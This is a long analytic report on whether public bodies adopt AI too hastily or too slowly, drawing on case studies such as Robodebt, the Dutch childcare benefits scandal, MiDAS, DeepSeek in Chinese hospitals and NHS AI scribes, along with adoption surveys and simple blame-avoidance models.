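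In the year to September 2025, DOT&E considered testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, according to its own report. These proportions were similar to those of the previous nine years. Testing was inadequate partly because some systems had reached the field before operational tests. Hasty fielding was therefore a problem before the AI strategy, and a marked rise in later years would be a sign that the strategy had made it worse.

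The same report rated four of 11 systems (36%) as effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With so few systems, the difference could easily be due to chance.

These figures may become harder for outsiders to follow. According to the letter from members of Congress, the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website by the end of July 2026. The members asked Hegseth to restore them.

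Concern about AI in combat has meanwhile grown. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covered a hearing in Washington in September. The risk the critics describe is serious, but their warning does not show that the January memorandum caused any particular unit to check targets less carefully.

On 29 June, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a new review of AI at the Pentagon, which may provide better evidence. The most useful records for such a review would be the Barrier Removal Board's decisions, with the reason for each waiver, the check it removed and what the unit did instead.

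## Case reports: what drove hasty deployments in public services

Investigators who examine a single failure can read emails and question officials, so their reports often contain evidence of motive that surveys and directives lack. The most useful reports establish what a public body deployed, which check was missing, who was harmed and why officials rushed.

Three scandals of the 2010s are among the best-documented cases. They involved automated systems that were mostly much simpler than current AI, but the officials responsible also had to decide how much checking to do before deploying them.

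### Three older systems for catching overpayments

Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The department took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing.

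Staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the person who received the letter had to disprove the debt. The department was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it used to send in a year.

Australia's Robodebt scheme had no legal basis. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging people's income did not comply with social security law, but the proposal that went to cabinet left out the warning. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It traced the scheme largely to a search for budget savings. Ministers wanted to look tough on welfare fraud, and officials offered them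 a measure that was supposed to save more than A$1 billion.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had a similar political origin. News broke in 2013 that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits, and politicians demanded a harder line on fraud. From that year, the tax office scored applications for childcare benefit with a model that learned from past cases, and staff reviewed the ones it rated riskiest. Lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that nobody told the staff why the model had picked an application, which left them little information to base their review on.

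The tax office often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a minor error, such as a missing signature. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and many were driven deep into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Amnesty also reported that anti-fraud work had to pay for itself, which gave officials a reason to recover as much money as they could.

It is uncertain how much of the Dutch harm came from the model. In its 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee put much of the blame on harsh legislation and on judges who upheld a strict reading of it. Human investigators also picked out many of the families. A better-tested model would still have sent people to an office that treated them harshly.

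Michigan's unemployment agency went furthest in automating fraud decisions. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, compared claims with employers' records and sent questions to anyone whose details did not match. Many of the questions went to online accounts that people no longer used. If someone did not reply within ten days, the system could automatically classify the claim as fraudulent, and the agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount.

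The state later reviewed these decisions and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but staff probably caught many errors and still missed many others. The agency had wanted to replace an ageing system, catch more fraud and cut costs, and it reduced its staff by about a third. Michigan held no public inquiry on the scale of Australia's, so there is less evidence of the agency's motives.

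Neither the Australian nor the Dutch inquiry named competition with another agency or country as a main cause. More time for testing might not have prevented Robodebt's failure, since officials already had legal advice against the scheme. The value of waiting depends on whether officials are willing to act on what they learn.

### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

The rush by Chinese hospitals to adopt DeepSeek's language model is the best candidate for a deployment driven by competition. The Chinese company released the model in January 2025, and hospitals could run it on their own computers without a licence fee. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and social media accounts of China's top 100 hospitals for announcements about the model. The first deployment came on 10 February, less than four weeks after the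 release. Within a month there were 37 deployments at 33 hospitals, and by late June there were 58 at 48 hospitals.

Other hospitals were also adopting DeepSeek's AI. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) reports that at least 300 had done so by early March. The Wire China cites a count of more than 755 hospitals and clinics by May.

Of the 58 deployments at top hospitals, 35 were meant to help with diagnosis and 23 with recommending treatment. Yet hospitals mentioned an assessment before deployment in only 21 cases, gave results in 13 and identified risks in five, and no hospital explained how it had done the testing.

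Some hospitals may have tested the model without announcing it, so these figures are a lower limit. But Jiang and colleagues argue that most hospitals had too little time for a thorough assessment. Early adopters could not rely on published research instead. The first study of DeepSeek in health care that Jiang and colleagues found appeared on 28 February, and more than 90 hospitals had reportedly adopted the model by then.

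The hospitals that published results reported 90–100% accuracy in diagnosis, while researchers who compared DeepSeek's answers with known diagnoses found between 62% and 89%. Without details of the hospitals' tests, outsiders cannot tell whether their versions were better or their test cases easier. The researchers' evidence was also limited. Half the studies used 21 cases or fewer, most used simulated patients, and none tested a model that these hospitals had deployed. A later review by Zhang and colleagues, covering publications up to November 2025, still found that performance varied between medical specialties.

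Jiang and colleagues documented no harm to patients. They also point out that announcing a deployment does not mean doctors are using it much.

The claim that rivalry drove hospitals' rush to adopt DeepSeek comes mainly from a commentary in *JAMA* by Zeng, Qin and colleagues, who asked whether adoption had been "too fast, too soon". In a Taipei Times column (2025), Catherine Thorbecke quotes their view that "social media discourse" was pressing hospitals to adopt the model to avoid looking "technologically backward". Jiang and colleagues also mention competitive pressure, but cite the commentary for it, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Neither team reports asking hospital managers why they adopted the model.

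If the commentary is right, the hospitals were probably competing more for status than for patients. According to The Wire China, about 10% of China's hospitals are in the top tier, and they account for half of all admissions. People travel long distances to them because they distrust local doctors. A hospital that already has more patients than it can comfortably treat has little reason to buy software to attract more, but its leaders may still care about looking modern.

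*Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, supports the idea that prestige mattered elsewhere in the Chinese state. It summarises a report by the Chinese news site Leiphone on "all-in-one machines", computers sold with DeepSeek already installed. State-owned companies and local governments bought them largely to boast of having DeepSeek, and few ordered more.

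A machine bought for show may do little harm if nobody relies on it. Sellers told Leiphone that hospital leaders often asked no questions after a demonstration, and that suppliers commonly announced an installation as finished before doing most of the work. The Chinese figures may therefore overstate the speed of deployment.

Other motives are at least as well documented. The model was cheap, and hospitals knew what the government wanted because the National Health Commission had published a list of more than 80 uses for AI in health care in 2024. Suppliers often serve leading hospitals for free, The Wire China reports, because they can then advertise these clients to hospitals that will pay. Patients added to the pressure by bringing DeepSeek's treatment plans to appointments and insisting that doctors follow them.

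China's shortage of skilled doctors could justify some haste, but mostly outside its top 100 hospitals. In one study that The Wire China cites, possibly only one in five village clinicians recognised unstable angina, a form of heart disease. In another, the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot was right about asthma and angina 77% of the time, compared with 25% for doctors in a small city, but it ordered many unnecessary tests and unsuitable drugs. Patients at the top 100 hospitals already see some of the best doctors, so they had less to lose if their hospital spent three months on testing. Using DeepSeek for diagnosis there within weeks was probably premature.

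Some officials and experts tried to set limits. In Fujian Daily's *福医附一医院完成DeepSeek与医院核心业务系统的整合*, a teaching hospital describes connecting DeepSeek to its patient records and other core systems. The same page reports that officials in Hunan province had banned internet hospitals, which treat patients online, from letting AI generate prescriptions.

Detailed guidance appeared in a journal's fifth issue of 2025, after hundreds of hospitals had already deployed DeepSeek. *医疗机构部署DeepSeek专家共识* ("Expert consensus on the deployment of DeepSeek in medical institutions"; Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a hospital should assess before, during and after deployment.

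### Unapproved note-taking tools in the NHS

In England, doctors started using ambient AI tools before their employers had approved them, and NHS England then tried to stop the use of tools that had skipped the required checks. Wes Streeting, the health secretary at the time, said in 2025 that he had heard "down the pub" about clinicians "getting ahead of the game" in this way. He said he was not encouraging it, but he took it as a sign that staff wanted change.

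In April 2025, NHS England wrote to doctors about the benefits of the tools and set minimum standards. On 9 June, its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote again to warn that tools that did not meet the standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice" (Newsio, 2025, reposting a Sky News investigation). Suppliers, many of which had not complied with basic rules, were approaching NHS organisations directly.

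According to SSLMCs, which represents family doctors in Surrey and Sussex, NHS England required any tool that summarises a consultation to be registered as at least a class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk category. Before using one, a hospital or practice had to assess its clinical safety and its effects on data protection.

NHS England gave this order when the government was about to speed up the spread of the tools through its ten-year plan for the NHS, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025). So a public body can restrict some versions of a popular technology even under pressure to expand its use. But NHS England went on promoting the tools that did comply, and it is unclear how many trusts and practices stopped using the others.

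Price-Forbes also warned that trusts, practices or individual clinicians would be liable for harm from non-compliant tools. In the earlier example of two hospitals, liability made each more willing to wait. Liability is less effective when the buyer cannot judge the product. David Wrigley of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, told Sky News that family doctors lacked the technical knowledge to check the tools and needed NHS England to do it for them. Digital Health News' *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools* reports that the BMA nevertheless had to advise practices to carry out their own safety assessments because they were "ultimately responsible for any consequences".

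The central check that followed was light. NHS England published a register of suppliers in January 2026, but suppliers certify themselves as meeting its standards (Hassey and Gooch, 2026, *The Silent Consultation, Where’s Wally? & Nobody's Story*).

Whether the tools counted as medical devices also remained unsettled. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) introduces a letter to trusts about new guidance from the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. A month later, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the MHRA had not classified the tools as medical devices and that nobody oversaw them across England, although 27 different ones were in use.

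Stanciuc describes errors collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. A patient heard that they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, because a tool had dropped the word "null" from the test result. Another tool replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A third recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Such notes read fluently, so a busy doctor can easily sign them, and it was often patients who noticed the errors.

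Healthwatch's cases show that serious errors happen, but they don't show how often, or whether doctors make fewer when they type their own notes. There is better data on the benefits. Pharmacy Business describes a study of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine NHS sites in London. Clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients when they used the tools, and emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift.

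Even a study of this size could miss rare errors. If a tool made a dangerous mistake once in 5,000 consultations, 17,000 consultations would contain about three, and researchers would find them only by comparing the notes with what people had said. At the same rate, a service that used the tool in a million consultations a week would produce 200 dangerous mistakes weekly.

Practices that used the non-compliant tools probably did so prematurely. Waiting for a compliant tool would have delayed the time savings by some months, but the tool would have had a safety assessment. The case against the compliant tools is weaker, because their benefits are substantial and nobody has measured the harm.

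Workload is the clearest motive here. Anil Mehta, a family doctor who used a compliant tool, told Sky News that paperwork took up 30% of the working week. Suppliers were competing hard for customers, which may have sped up adoption, but there is no sign that practices were trying to keep up with each other.

### Cheap AI and fewer staff in American agencies

ProPublica reported in April 2026 that US federal agencies could use OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents under agreements the Trump administration announced in 2025. At these prices, an agency may adopt a tool without anyone having to argue that it is worth buying.

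ProPublica based its warning about these offers on an earlier case. After cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked technology companies for help, and Microsoft offered agencies a free security upgrade. Agencies that installed it had little choice but to pay when the free period ended, because moving to a competitor would have been difficult and expensive. Microsoft says its only goal was to meet an urgent government request.

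Foreign adversaries helped to create that opening, but agencies were defending themselves against attacks, not trying to match another country's software. The same could happen with AI without any foreign threat. If moving 5,000 staff to a cheaper chatbot would cost $1.2 million, the original supplier can charge up to $1.2 million more than its competitor over the agency's planning period before the agency has a reason to leave. The supplier's offer may still be a good deal, as long as the agency counts the cost of leaving before it accepts.

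The missing safeguard may be independent security review. The US government set up FedRAMP in 2011 to check the security of cloud services, which now include AI. ProPublica found that FedRAMP had approved a major Microsoft product despite serious doubts about the product's security, partly because it lacked the resources to continue a review that had already lasted five years. After cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, FedRAMP has even fewer staff and describes its support staff as an "absolute minimum". Agencies therefore rely more on outside assessors paid by the suppliers.

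The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the programme had stronger oversight than before and that professional auditors had no inherent conflict of interest. ProPublica did not identify an AI tool that passed a weak review and then caused harm. Its evidence concerns older software, so it shows how cheap offers and thin oversight could lead to premature deployment, but not that they have done so with AI. The government has since tightened its approach to purchasing. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA had issued rules on buying AI that agencies could use at once, ahead of formal rulemaking.

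Staff cuts can also remove the people who would check an AI system's work. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable", blamed a lack of staff and contract support. But Will reports that Rojas would let AI agents run without a person only if the agency had a good system for managing risk, had analysed its networks and kept a buffer zone between those networks and the outside world.

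Those conditions protect mainly against intruders and runaway software. They would give less protection to a farmer whose application an agent wrongly rejects, because a well-secured system can still make bad decisions. Rojas was giving an opinion at a conference, and Will reports no system that the department had left unsupervised and no resulting harm, so this is evidence only of a motive for weakening a safeguard.

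Officials at other agencies in the same government took different positions. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously. Tight resources do not always loosen checks. The Library of Congress tests ideas in a controlled environment, and its staff shortage slows these experiments because it gets more proposals than it can support.

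Pressure can also come from an administration's political programme. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes growing concern that AI will make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend as the Trump administration pursues deregulation.

Sometimes staff start using AI without anyone in charge deciding to deploy it. In 2023, the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to put sensitive data into generative AI tools, which many were already using to draft policy and letters. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) calls the underlying problem "speed asymmetry". An employee can start using a new tool in minutes, while a government needs months or years to write the rules. This kind of adoption resembles what happened with note-taking tools in England, and it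 does not require competition.

### How the motives compare

The table shows which motives have some evidence behind them in each of the seven main cases. "Main" marks the best-supported motive, and "Partly" marks a contributing one.

| Case | Rivals or peers | Savings or fraud targets | Staff cuts | Orders or political pressure | Vendors' offers | Workload or shortages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
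| Robodebt, Australia (older automation) | – | Main | – | Partly | – | – |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands (older automation) | – | Main | – | Partly | – | – |
| MiDAS, Michigan (older automation) | – | Main | Partly | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals | Main, on commentators' word | – | – | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Note-taking tools in the NHS | – | – | – | Partly | Partly | Main |
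| Cheap AI for US agencies | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | Main | – |
| Human oversight at the US Agriculture Department | – | – | Main | – | – | – |

Competition is the leading explanation in only one of the seven cases, the Chinese one. It is also part of the background in the case of cheap AI for US agencies, because the Trump administration wants the United States to dominate AI and presses agencies to adopt it. The leading explanation for the Chinese case could change if interviews with managers showed that low cost or government encouragement had mattered more.

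The cases better support the broader claim that public bodies drop checks when they are under some kind of pressure. The affected checks were usually ones that took staff time, such as asking an employer for pay records or assessing a tool before use. Targets for savings and staff cuts threaten such checks directly, because the checks are part of the cost officials are trying to reduce. A rival's progress threatens them only by giving officials more reason to avoid delay.

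### Why the sample is misleading

The six-out-of-seven figure cannot be used to estimate how often motives other than competition cause hasty deployment, because the three older cases come from agencies that had no competitors. An Australian who disliked Robodebt, for example, could not claim benefits from a different department. These cases show that agencies can deploy systems hastily without competition, but they are not evidence of what happens where competitors exist.

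Some harms are much easier to discover than others. People wrongly told they owe a debt get a letter stating the amount, and they can complain, find others in the same position and go to court. A patient whose doctor accepts a wrong suggestion from an AI system may never learn that the system was involved. Hospitals compete more than benefits offices do, so public inquiries may miss the failures that competition causes.

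Looking only at failures also makes haste seem more common than it is. Suppose public bodies deploy 1,000 systems, 900 carefully and 100 in a hurry. If 1% of the careful deployments and 10% of the hurried ones fail badly, journalists who investigate every bad failure will find nine careful deployments and ten hurried ones. More than half of their cases will involve haste, although only 10% of all deployments did.

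Harmful delays are even harder to find. A patient whose doctor is distracted by typing does not know that a better tool was available, and has nobody to sue. Governments rarely hold inquiries into why a system was not installed. The London study of note-taking tools is unusual because it measured what patients would lose by waiting, but it caused less alarm than a single word missing from a test result.

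A fairer sample would start from a list of deployments drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. US agencies publish inventories of their uses of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) combined these with jobs data, official memoranda and interviews to study how adoption was progressing. A researcher could pick entries at random and find out when each system was tested, when staff began using it and what reasons officials gave at the time. The inventories probably leave out tools that employees use without telling anyone.

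## Surveys and measures of whether public bodies move too slowly

Public bodies can also endanger people by adopting AI too late. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government is falling behind private companies in adopting AI and that this will hurt it in a crisis.

### The adoption gap argument

Governments may need AI to supervise AI. Vaintrob's examples include systems that test new models, scan markets for manipulation and monitor compliance with export controls. A regulator that still works by hand could miss harmful activity by companies whose software acts thousands of times a day. It could not adopt AI quickly in an emergency, because it would first have to train staff, vet new hires and update old computer systems.

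Slow adoption could also leave agencies dependent on their suppliers. Without skilled staff, an agency cannot check a company's safety claims or judge whether a competitor's product is better. Vaintrob cites Microsoft as an example, which has about 85% of the US government market for office software and is very difficult to replace.

According to this argument, delaying AI adoption may lead an agency to deploy it prematurely later. Pressure to automate builds while the agency holds back, until a conspicuous failure or a new administration forces a change. The agency then has a few months to do what it could have done over several years, so it cuts corners on testing and security. By then, AI systems may act more independently, so their mistakes do more damage, and fewer companies may sell them, so the agency has less bargaining power.

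A regulator that buys AI because banks use it has a practical reason to do so, since its old methods work less well once the banks have changed theirs. How useful the tool is therefore depends partly on what others have adopted. This reason usually doesn't apply when a ministry buys a chatbot because another country's ministry has one.

Vaintrob warns that adopting AI could give the people who control government systems too much power, and that other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Vaintrob favours measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff and improving data. Vaintrob also argues that safeguards should be simple, because agencies tend to drop burdensome ones in a crisis, when safeguards are most needed.

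One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted *The AI Adoption Gap* to discuss the dangers more thoroughly, including greater government dependence on AI. A commenter on LessWrong challenged Vaintrob's proposal to prepare emergency tools and teams outside government, arguing that agencies would still have to approve the tools, buy them and train staff during the crisis. If so, outside preparation is a poor substitute for starting early.

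### Is the public sector still behind?

Much of Vaintrob's evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Between 2017 and 2023, AI jobs rose from 0.5% to 2% of private job advertisements but stayed at about 0.25% of public ones. Vaintrob calls this a fourfold difference, although these figures imply an eightfold one. The Pentagon accounted for 82% of the $675 million that federal agencies had committed to AI contracts by August 2023, though it usually accounted for less than half of federal IT spending.

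Vaintrob also cites a late-2024 survey by Amazon Web Services of 839 IT decision-makers in government, education, health care and nonprofit organisations. In it, 12% said their organisation had adopted generative AI, while another survey found that 28% of American adults used it for work. But people can use a chatbot at work even if their employer hasn't adopted one. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that at the end of 2025 about 18% of American firms had adopted AI, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Comparing public organisations with private individuals will therefore exaggerate how far the organisations lag.

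Gallup asked employees in both sectors the same questions, which makes the comparison fairer. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* gives the American results for the last quarter of 2025.

| | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Use it daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |
| Use it less often than that | 22% | 16% |
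| Say their organisation has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |

The share of public-sector employees using AI at all rose from 17% in mid-2023 to 28% in mid-2024, and by this measure they have since caught up.

However, the public sector's mix of jobs makes its gap in AI use look smaller than it is. Makridis notes that office workers use AI most and that they make up a smaller share of the private workforce. In a hypothetical example, 40% of office workers and 15% of other workers use AI frequently. If 40% of private employees work in offices, the private rate is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 15 = 25%, as in Gallup's survey. If 60% of public employees work in offices and use AI at the same rates, the public rate should be 30%. The actual public rate is 21%, so the gap after adjusting for job mix would be nine points instead of four.

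The size of the gap also depends on which private firms are used for comparison. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. A government department is more like a large company than a small one. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the bureau's data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October 2026.

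Private use is also rising fast, so these comparisons go out of date quickly. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share of all US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% around the start of October 2026. Among health care and social assistance businesses, it rose from 18.1% to 27.6%. Public employees may have kept pace since Gallup's survey or fallen behind again.

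In official inventories, Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses of AI at federal agencies in 2025, five times as many as in 2023, although clearer reporting rules explain some of the increase. Nearly 60% of the uses whose status was known were still pilots or had not reached deployment. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the total, while the 11 small agencies that reported had only 60 between them. The inventories leave out the Pentagon and some intelligence agencies.

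Vaintrob's claim of a general lag is therefore out of date for casual use by staff. It holds up better for regular use, planning and specialist jobs, which matter more than casual use for supervising powerful companies.

### Why agencies can be slow whatever others do

Officials usually have more to lose from a visible failure than from a quiet delay. Suppose a tool would do as much good if it works as harm if it fails. The public is better off with the tool if its chance of working is above 50%. But if the official who approves it would get 1 unit of credit for a success and 10 units of blame for a failure, the official will approve it only if that chance is above 10/11, or about 91%. Political scientists call this behaviour blame avoidance. A rival's progress will not change this behaviour as long as nobody blames the official for waiting.

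Support from superiors can help public employees adopt AI. Several federal technologists who had expanded successful pilots told Brookings that a supervisor's explicit permission to experiment had been important. White House orders under both Biden and Trump also gave such people official backing. Gallup similarly found that in public organisations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees whose managers actively supported it used it frequently, compared with 37% of those with little support. Managers may also be more supportive where AI is more useful, so support probably explains only part of the difference.

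Purchasing and budget rules cause further delay. Federal agencies begin planning their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Approval to collect feedback from the public can take six to nine months. Security rules also limit which tools agencies can use. According to *The AI Adoption Gap*, the General Services Administration reportedly gave up on Cursor, a popular AI tool for programmers, because its maker did not plan to seek FedRAMP approval.

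Low pay makes it hard for public agencies to hire people who understand AI. Vaintrob cites an analysis in which advertised salaries were about 50% higher in the private sector. Brookings found that just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the federal government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. The share rose to about 8% in 2024, but hiring then fell, and the Trump administration's job cuts may have removed many recent recruits because new employees are easier to dismiss. In hiring, competition from companies therefore slows agencies down by taking the people who could build or test their systems.

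Old computer systems and disorganised data are another obstacle. Vaintrob describes a plan by the Department of Government Efficiency for a seemingly simple tool to help staff navigate one agency's main portal. *Wired* reported that someone would first have to map every database and describe its contents by hand, which could take years.

Nikiforova and colleagues found similar problems across countries. They reviewed 43 studies, asked 21 experts to comment and identified 13 challenges, including poor data, outdated infrastructure, unclear responsibilities and uncertain financial returns. They linked about half of these to mimetic pressure (pressure to copy other organisations), especially in how agencies choose tools and govern AI.

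This is weak evidence that copying speeds up adoption. The researchers used their own judgement to assign the pressures, then had the experts review the assignments, but did not measure how strong the pressures were. They were also explaining why obstacles arise and persist. For example, an agency that copies its peers' choice of supplier may end up tied to the same inflexible system. Their literature search ended in September 2024, so it missed most research on the recent spread of generative AI in government.

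### What delay could cost in medicine

Delay could do serious harm in medicine if AI diagnoses patients much better than doctors do. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

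The harm from delay can be estimated for a hypothetical hospital that sees 200 very hard cases a year. If the full advantage of 47 percentage points carried over to its wards, the system would produce 94 more correct diagnoses a year. If one in ten of these spared a patient serious harm, about nine patients a year would benefit.

But there is a 20% chance that the system works badly with this hospital's patients and records. It would then help nobody and seriously harm ten people before anyone noticed. A local test would reveal the problem, so skipping it harms 0.2 × 10 = 2 patients on average. Waiting for the test also harms 0.8 × 9.4, or about 7.5, patients a year on average, because there is an 80% chance that the system works and they are going without it. The test is worth doing only if it takes less than about three months.

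If only a quarter of the advantage remains outside the simulation, delay harms about 1.9 patients a year, and the hospital can test for nearly 13 months before the delay does more harm than the test prevents. In either case, it would be reckless to skip a test that takes a few weeks and harmful to let one run for two years.

Some of the advantage seen in simulation would probably disappear on real wards. Real patients forget symptoms, records go missing, and people get worse while they wait for results. Very hard cases are also rare, so a system that excels at them may still order too many tests for people with ordinary illnesses. Doctors would normally work with the system instead of competing against it, and they might ignore its good advice or accept its bad advice. A correct diagnosis also helps only if it leads to better treatment. A trial on real wards is therefore still necessary,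 though a simulation can justify running it urgently.

The harm from delay in office work is less clear. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* reports that 175 trained state employees in Pennsylvania said ChatGPT saved them an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Perhaps people saved time without producing more, or too few of them used AI for the savings to show.

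A government that lagged behind these firms until recently may therefore have lost little. But the executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. A ministry with 10,000 staff that went without such a gain would forgo about as much work each year as 140 employees do. AI has also improved quickly since the period the executives were describing, so past results may understate the losses from further delay.

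### What officials and experts say about pressure

Surveys of public managers tend to ask what stops them from adopting AI, and much less often why they adopt it. In the Amazon Web Services survey, two-thirds of the decision-makers said their organisation had found generative AI difficult to adopt. They mentioned uncertainty about its uses, the cost of connecting it to old systems, public trust and data security. These answers help explain slow adoption, but a manager who bought a tool because a neighbouring agency had one could give the same answers.

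AI experts worry about competition, but mostly about competition to build AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers.

One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which "AI developers or state-like actors" race to develop, deploy and apply AI for strategic or economic advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. This definition covers an army racing a foreign army, but not a hospital trying to keep up with a neighbouring hospital.

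Experts split 100% probability among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Competitive dynamics had an average severity of 3.49, between "substantial" and "severe", which tied it for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. With pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, the chance fell to about 7%, one of the largest reductions for any risk.

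These numbers are uncertain. Experts rated the severity of risks only in areas they knew, and 68 of the 272 listed competitive dynamics as one of those areas. Specialists in a danger may be unusually worried about it, and Saeri and colleagues note that they tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than skilled forecasters do. Only 12 of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer worked for a government, so the ratings are weak evidence of what public managers experience.

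The experts' written comments suggest how a race between developers could affect a hospital with no rivals. One expert wrote that such races lead to more lobbying for deregulation and let large suppliers set standards in practice. A hospital could then have weaker safeguards even if its managers were in no hurry. Another expert thought companies could easily slow the race, for example by forming a jointly owned insurer that policed its members, but was less certain about competition between countries.

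### Slow on average, hasty in places

The US government appears to be both slow and hasty in adopting AI. Most of its recorded uses of AI have not reached deployment. But Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed uses that agencies classed as high-impact in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Missing information does not prove that an agency skipped a test, and agencies had until April 2026 to put the full set of safeguards in place. Still, some of these systems were already the main basis for decisions about people.

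Averages hide this mixture of late and early adopters. Suppose 90 of 100 agencies adopt a useful tool two years too late and ten adopt it one year too early. The average agency is 1.7 years late, and a minister might reasonably conclude that the government is too slow. But an order that makes every agency move a year faster would help the 90 and leave the other ten two years early. Agencies that already cut corners would also find the order easiest to follow, since they have fewer checks to complete.

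Employees can also use AI hastily when their organisation is slow to adopt it. Reboot Democracy describes a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria who had no training in AI and used ChatGPT to help draft a report for a children's court. The worker entered confidential details about the family and did not notice that the generated text understated signs of danger. Clear rules, an approved tool and some training might have prevented this, but an employer that puts off decisions about AI does not provide them.

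Uncertainty about the rules for using AI seems to be common. InnovateUS, which trains American public employees, surveyed more than 106,000 of them before their courses. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) states that 51% had never used generative AI, and that 19% of these non-users were unsure whether their employer allowed it. People who sign up for a course may know less about AI than their colleagues, so the figures may not represent the whole workforce.

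Blame can also make senior officials hasty instead of cautious. The official in the earlier example demanded a 91% chance of success. Now suppose a scandal exposes how far behind the agency is, and the official expects 6 units of blame for still not having the tool. Approval becomes the safer choice for the official whenever the chance of success is above 4/11, or about 36%. The public would still be better off without any tool that has less than a 50% chance of working, so the change in expected blame alone has made the official too hasty instead of too slow.

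This supports Vaintrob's warning about a late rush, but the warning is still a forecast, and Vaintrob gives no example of an agency that put off AI for years and then deployed it carelessly. In the two pandemic years, Brazil's public health system bought three-quarters of the new CT scanners it acquired from 2015 to 2021, so a crisis can trigger purchases that were delayed for years. But doctors already knew how to use CT scanners, so rushing to buy them was much less risky than rushing to deploy new AI systems would be.

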